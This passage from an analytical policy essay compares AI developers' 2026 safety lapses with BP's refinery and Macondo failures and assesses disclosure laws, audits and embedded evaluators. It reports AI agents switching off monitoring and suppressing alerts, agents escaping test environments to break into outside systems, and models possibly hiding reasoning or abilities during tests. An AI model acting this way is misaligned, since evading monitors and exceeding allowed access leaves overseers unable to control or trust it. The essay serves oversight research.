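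Early that month, OpenAI also admitted finding that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may have installed the monitoring as planned, so this is better evidence that the monitoring was ineffective than that OpenAI broke its own rules.

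In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). This shows that OpenAI had begun to use the framework, but not whether it left any incidents out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is a longer account of lapses. Anthropic published it on 31 August, a month after reporting that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admitted several weaknesses in its own practice:

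- It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.
- It had watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.
- Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing.
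- Reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer than they should have been.

The dismissed warnings look most like a compliance gap, because Anthropic had a process for catching the flawed tasks and people did not always apply it properly. The reviewers may also have faced too many warnings, since by spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

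Anthropic did not describe any of these lapses as a breach of its published framework. Some involve engineering practices that a framework might not cover, so the post is better evidence of how well the company controlled its risks than of whether it kept its promises. The company had also begun to correct some of the problems before the incidents became public. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and by early summer most teams had met the targets for returning to their normal work.

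The most serious admission may be in the risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. But the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Over those eleven months, 133 million chats would average about 400,000 a day.

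This was a coverage gap, like the one at Macondo. But BP knew that its blowout plans left out hired rigs, whereas Anthropic had not noticed that its filters were off. A weekly test of the contractors' system, using a harmless question that the filters should have blocked, would probably have exposed the problem.

Anthropic also had to retroactively revise its published risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons for the worse, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The earlier rating presumably assumed that the filters were working. An outsider who had read the previous report carefully would have been misled, even if everyone who wrote it was honest.

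Such disclosures need careful comparison, because a company that searches for its own faults and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither. BP had the same problem with its valve review at Toledo. Anthropic's long list of lapses is good evidence that its safeguards had gaps, but not that they had more gaps than those of a company that has published no list.

### Allegations that companies broke their own rules

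The most direct official allegation came on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI. In July, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring.

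OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press reported that he also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Neither reply addresses whether OpenAI broke its own policies, which it could have done even if other companies had the same difficulty controlling their models.

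The state has not yet proven its claim, and "internal policies" may mean unpublished instructions to staff rather than the Preparedness Framework. The complaint relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, so a judge could find that OpenAI endangered the public without deciding whether it followed its framework.

The complaint contains more incidents than OpenAI's September disclosure. According to the California Attorney General, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may cover different periods and kinds of behaviour, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI hid more than 70 serious events. But California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If so, even a state government with subpoena powers could not get the records needed to explain the difference.

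Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the five developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm from their technology. It mainly disputes whether the companies can control the risk at all. If the plaintiffs are right, the models would be unsafe even if the companies followed their frameworks perfectly.

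Employees can see more of a company's safety practices than plaintiffs can. David Robinson, who led the work on the safety reports that accompanied each major OpenAI launch, including the one for its main new model, GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his view that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Robinson's experience gives this view weight, but he blamed the culture more than any specific rule, so his criticism does not show that OpenAI skipped a step in its framework.

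In September, The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can check a promise to publish more easily than most promises, because they can look for the document. If the document is missing, they still can't tell whether OpenAI did the assessment and kept it private or never did it.

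The watchdog's earlier dispute with OpenAI shows how unclear wording can prevent outsiders from determining whether a company followed its framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, a safety report on a new model, that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and described the decision as a precaution.

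The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It saw no evidence that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, and claimed that the company had violated a California AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced safety training, automated monitoring, controlled access to advanced capabilities and measures to enforce its rules. Much of this list is meant to stop people from misusing the model, whereas the disputed safeguards concern what the model might do by itself.

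OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. According to Fortune, it also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. That concession makes a clear breach hard to prove. But a company that explains a safety rule while releasing the first model the rule covers has an obvious interest in choosing the interpretation that is easier to meet.

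At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) could reject BP's "replacement in kind" argument about the blowdown drum because the written standard contained no such exemption. If an AI developer's safety framework is ambiguous, outsiders may never be able to determine as firmly whether the company followed it, however much evidence it releases.

### The 2026 incidents and the written safeguards

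The incidents in which developers' agents reached outside systems are evidence of whether developers followed their frameworks only where a description of the safeguards can be compared with what was in place. The table also includes the gap in Anthropic's filters, which did not involve a break-in.

| Safeguard | What the company had described | What was in place | When the public learned of the problem |
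|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bioweapon filters | Models with these safeguards from May 2025 | No filters on contractors' chats until April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's monitoring | Monitoring of coding agents used inside the company | Much weaker monitoring of tests, especially those run by outside partners | 30 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's test environments | Secure environments with robust monitoring, according to California | A flawed environment, and signs of escape that OpenAI ignored or missed, California alleges | 21 July 2026 |

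Anthropic described its monitoring of internal coding agents in an April report, but later admitted that this monitoring had missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Even if every statement in the April report was true, readers could have overestimated how closely the company watched its models. Readers of BP's reports could likewise have overestimated how closely BP oversaw the rigs it hired.

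Anthropic took much longer to detect its earliest incident than to disclose it. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the incident occurred in April and went undetected for roughly three months. The company began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, and reported its own incidents a week later. Adequate monitoring might have brought disclosure forward by three months, far more than the few days that faster reporting would have gained.

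The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a reasonable reading of the dates, although Anthropic might eventually have found the incidents in a routine review. OpenAI did not find its problem alone either, according to the California complaint, which says the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

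If Anthropic discovered the filter gap in April, when the filters started running, it waited about four months to tell the public. Anthropic may have had good reason to delay, since announcing a gap in a bioweapon filter before fixing it could help someone exploit it. That reason would have been much weaker after the repair.

These incidents do not show that the companies had ignored their frameworks' tests. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Staff could have completed every planned audit and still released the model without knowing of the danger, much as technicians at Texas City could test an alarm without finding the hole in its float. Anthropic has since added tests for such behaviour, including a deliberately faulty task that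 a model cannot solve within the rules.

In November Anthropic criticised another common kind of test, which measures how often a model refuses single harmful requests. Kumari explained in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model may refuse one such request but give way over a longer conversation, so a high refusal rate may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use. A developer could therefore run such tests as promised and still have an effectiveness gap.

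### Open revision and silent departure

A company can also abandon a commitment by removing it from its framework. Anthropic did this openly in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously committed to pausing development unilaterally in some circumstances, but under the new version it would only consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated earlier pledges to pause.

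These revisions weakened the frameworks, but they are not evidence that the companies secretly broke them. Anyone can compare two published versions, as the Baker Panel did with BP's standards. A critic can fairly accuse Anthropic of abandoning a valuable commitment, but would need different evidence to show that Anthropic ignored the commitment while it was still in print.

Revisions to a framework make a company's record of following it harder to interpret. Suppose a company is on course to keep 18 of 20 promises and deletes the other two before they fall due. Its score rises from 90 percent to 100 percent without any change in its behavior. A fair assessment would judge each model against the framework in force during its development and list the promises the company had recently removed.

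Silent departures from a framework are much harder to detect because the published text stays the same. The eleven months without filters on contractors' chats had nearly the same effect, though apparently by accident, and outsiders learned of the gap only because Anthropic reported it. An AI developer could have similar gaps in its tests, its security or its rules for internal use that no one could detect by reading its framework.

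No outside body appears to have published a full check of whether a developer has followed its own framework, so there is no independent evidence on whether staff usually run every promised test, finish it before release and act on the result. Outside reviews have mostly followed incidents. OpenAI pointed to independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic planned to work with METR on a review of its incidents. Like the US Chemical Safety Board's work at Texas City, such reviews cannot show how often people ignore the same rules when nothing goes wrong.

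## Which external checks on AI frameworks would catch a gap like BP's

An outsider would have needed different evidence to find each of BP's gaps before the accidents, from the timetable for introducing OMS to the float inside an alarm. By December 2026, AI developers faced several outside checks and had promised others, but most of these checks still depended heavily on what the developers chose to write down and show.

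### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No law had required BP to follow OMS, but SB 53 requires each of these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

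SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Unlike the investors who sued BP, California's attorney general would not have to prove that anyone lost money.

The difficulty is learning of a breach at all. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is mostly right, though developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The companies write these summaries themselves, and the public cannot see them.

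Legislators had considered a stronger bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, they removed these internal-use assessments from public disclosure, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Contractors who knew other plants had been among the best-informed critics at Texas City. SB 53's own whistleblower protections now cover only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, although other employees keep their rights under general labour law.

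Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A similar rule would not have covered the Macondo kick of March 2010, which hurt nobody.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the Act with California's law as a system of documents and reports that developers produce themselves.

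California passed two more laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws should make it easier to find a competent auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire one. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included audits in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. He predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

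### Audits in Illinois and investigations in Europe

An Illinois law signed on 6 July 2026 will require large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. Developers must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one.

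An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has more detailed rules for auditors. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

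An auditor with this access could probably find a compliance gap, for example by asking technicians about a test that a supervisor had recorded as complete. A coverage gap would be harder to find unless the auditor obtained a full list of the developer's models and their users. The audit is least suited to finding effectiveness gaps, because it checks the developer against its own framework.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and call on a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Testing a model directly could expose safeguards that exist on paper but don't work, which an audit of procedures would miss. But the Commission has to decide to investigate, and OSHA's powers over refineries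 achieved little in the years when it rarely used them. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that only the developer's staff use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. President Trump used it to encourage companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an evaluator to answer one narrow question.

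Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

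Someone with this access could have found that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on contractors' chats. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. A reviewer who worked mainly from such a report would probably have missed the filter gap for as long as Anthropic did.

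OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other evaluators. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look directly for an effectiveness gap by examining whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI decides what to show them based on the needs of each assessment. As thezvi notes, this is weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

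Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm it. This restriction could matter a great deal, since much of what the Telos consultants learned at Texas City came from employees. OpenAI also dismissed three people in autumn 2026, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI said the dismissals were for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

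Both companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, whose owner, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against such commercial ties.

The table gives a rough judgment of how each check would perform against BP's three kinds of gap.

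| Check | Position in December 2026 | Coverage gap | Compliance gap | Effectiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Unlikely to find it | Mostly through whistleblowers | Mostly after harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Unlikely to find it | Mostly through whistleblowers | Mostly after harm |
| Illinois audits | Start in 2028 | Possible with a full list of models and users | Likely to find it | Unlikely to find it |
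| European Commission | Powers in force | Possible for models on the European market | Possible if it investigates | Possible if it tests the model |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with terms unsettled | Depends on the evaluator's contract | Depends on the evaluator's contract | Depends on the evaluator's contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Under way | Likely in systems METR can see | Likely in systems METR can see | Possible |
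| Evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements signed | Only within agreed topics | Only within agreed topics | Possible within agreed topics |

### What a fuller review would examine

Researchers have proposed more systematic reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, so it isn't designed to find gaps in effectiveness. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

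One option Homewood and colleagues describe is to pair a large accounting firm, which knows how to check compliance but has little experience of advanced AI, with an AI evaluation firm that knows the technology but has little experience of compliance work. They also sort the evidence by how close it comes to daily work. Applying their categories to Texas City shows how much a check depends on which kind of evidence it uses.

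| Type of evidence | At an AI developer | At Texas City | What a reviewer would have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Published framework, signed statements by managers | Start-up procedure and its yearly certificate | Managers had certified the procedure as current |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | Initialled form for the alarm tests | The tests were complete, which was false |
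| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs | Conversations with technicians and operators | A supervisor had stopped the tests, and crews often overfilled the tower |
| Technical | System logs, live tests | Start-up data, inspection of the float | Crews exceeded the limits, and the drum's alarm could not work |

The most limited review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural evidence, and the company announces only that the review took place. Texas City would probably have passed such a review. In the fullest version, reviewers use all four types of evidence, and the company publishes a summary and gives the details privately to key stakeholders.

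In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to show readers how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system with limited internal information. At the second, auditors spend months in the company, rerun a sample of its tests and ask staff how they make decisions "in practice vs. policy". Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this second level soon. The top two levels, which are not yet feasible, would require years of access and, at the highest, checks able to rule out significant deception.

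Audits at the lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, so they might miss false sign-offs like those at Texas City. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one. An auditor who had visited only Thunder Horse, where BP owned the rig, would have found plans for preventing a blowout and might have assumed that BP's hired rigs had them too.

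The paper recommends publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the board and sometimes to regulators. It also recommends that findings lapse when the audited system changes, since someone may relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain business from such audits, but the BP record independently supports many of the paper's warnings.

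### One promise worked through

SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. To address this, a developer might promise that before its staff use a new model extensively, it will assess whether the model could evade monitoring, and that its head of safety will approve the safeguards.

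| Question | Loss of well control at BP | The invented AI promise |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Action plans covered only rigs BP owned | New models that staff use "extensively", but perhaps not contractors or test partners |
| Who must act? | BP had to "endeavor" to study hired rigs with their owners | A testing team and the head of safety |
| What record would exist? | A risk register and a major accident study | A dated assessment, an approval and a log of who used the model |
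| Who outside could see it? | Almost nobody before the court case | California officials see a summary, and auditors or embedded evaluators may see the originals |
| What would a breach look like? | No clear breach, because "endeavor" was so weak | Staff used the model extensively before the approval |

A compliance gap would be easy to prove with the original records. If the log showed that 400 engineers had used the model daily from 3 March, but the head of safety had only approved the safeguards on 20 March, the company would have broken its promise to approve them before extensive use. The company could reply that use by 400 engineers was not "extensive", so the framework would need to define the word.

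A coverage gap might not count as a breach. If contractors used the same model through a separate system, the company could say its promise covered only staff. California's officials probably would not notice the gap, because a summary of completed assessments need not mention missing ones.

There would be an effectiveness gap if the team completed its assessment and the head of safety approved the monitoring, but the model then switched it off, as OpenAI's internal agents were able to do.

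The coverage gap would be the easiest to look for. An auditor could ask for a list of every model in use and who can use it, then compare it with the list of assessments. The comparison requires no knowledge of AI, although the auditor would need to check the first list against computing records in case someone had left a model out. At BP, a similar comparison of hired rigs with major accident studies would have shown that none of the rigs had a study.

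### Where the comparison with BP is weak

Auditors can check safety frameworks even though the frameworks are new and developers expect to revise them as they learn. SB 53 requires developers to publish a materially changed framework, with their reasons, within 30 days, so an auditor can use whichever version applied at the time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But OMS was also new in 2010, and the gap at Macondo arose because BP had not finished rolling it out.

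This objection does identify a real drawback of enforcement, because fines for breaking a framework give companies a reason to keep it vague. SB 53 limits this by listing topics that every framework must address, but developers still decide how strict their thresholds are.

AI hazards are also less well understood. Engineers in 2005 knew what could happen if a tower overflowed, whereas AI developers cannot say with similar confidence which test results would come before a catastrophe. A model may also hide its abilities during a test. These problems greatly limit what any audit can establish about effectiveness. They matter much less for the other two gaps, since an auditor can check whether a filter was switched on without understanding how the model works. Evaluators can, however, run a dangerous test repeatedly on a copy of the model, while refinery inspectors have no way to rehearse a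 blowout at full scale.

The record of AI accidents is too short to show which broken promises matter most. Catastrophes in the chemical industry are also too rare to show this statistically, so engineers there learn from smaller failures as well. AI developers had several smaller failures in 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and urges California to make sure it receives reports of enough serious incidents. Widening the definition of a reportable incident to include near misses would help.

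The same report acknowledges that a few companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Two people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so the industry is hiring even from the pool of independent critics. METR works inside both companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described discussions about barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of evaluators.

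A shortage of experts makes effectiveness gaps hard to find. It matters less for the other gaps, which accountants can find by comparing dates and lists. The shortage is also a poor reason to let developers check themselves. BP had far more refining expertise than OSHA's small Houston team, but its managers still certified an out-of-date start-up procedure.

Audits can also become a paper exercise. Homewood and colleagues expect auditors to tick boxes where a framework's commitments are vague, and note that auditors have a reason to please large clients. The BP record and research on audits support this concern. A yearly report that a developer has "substantially complied", with the unfavorable parts redacted, could reassure people who should be worried.

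Even a superficial audit can reveal that a document is missing, such as a major accident study for a hired rig. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. To find problems other than missing documents, auditors would need to choose their own samples, talk to staff without managers present, and test safeguards without warning.

That kind of access is also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness in Capital One's cloud storage during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data. A developer that makes auditors read documents on its premises may therefore be protecting dangerous information or hiding an embarrassing record. In Illinois, much will depend on who decides which materials are "reasonably necessary".
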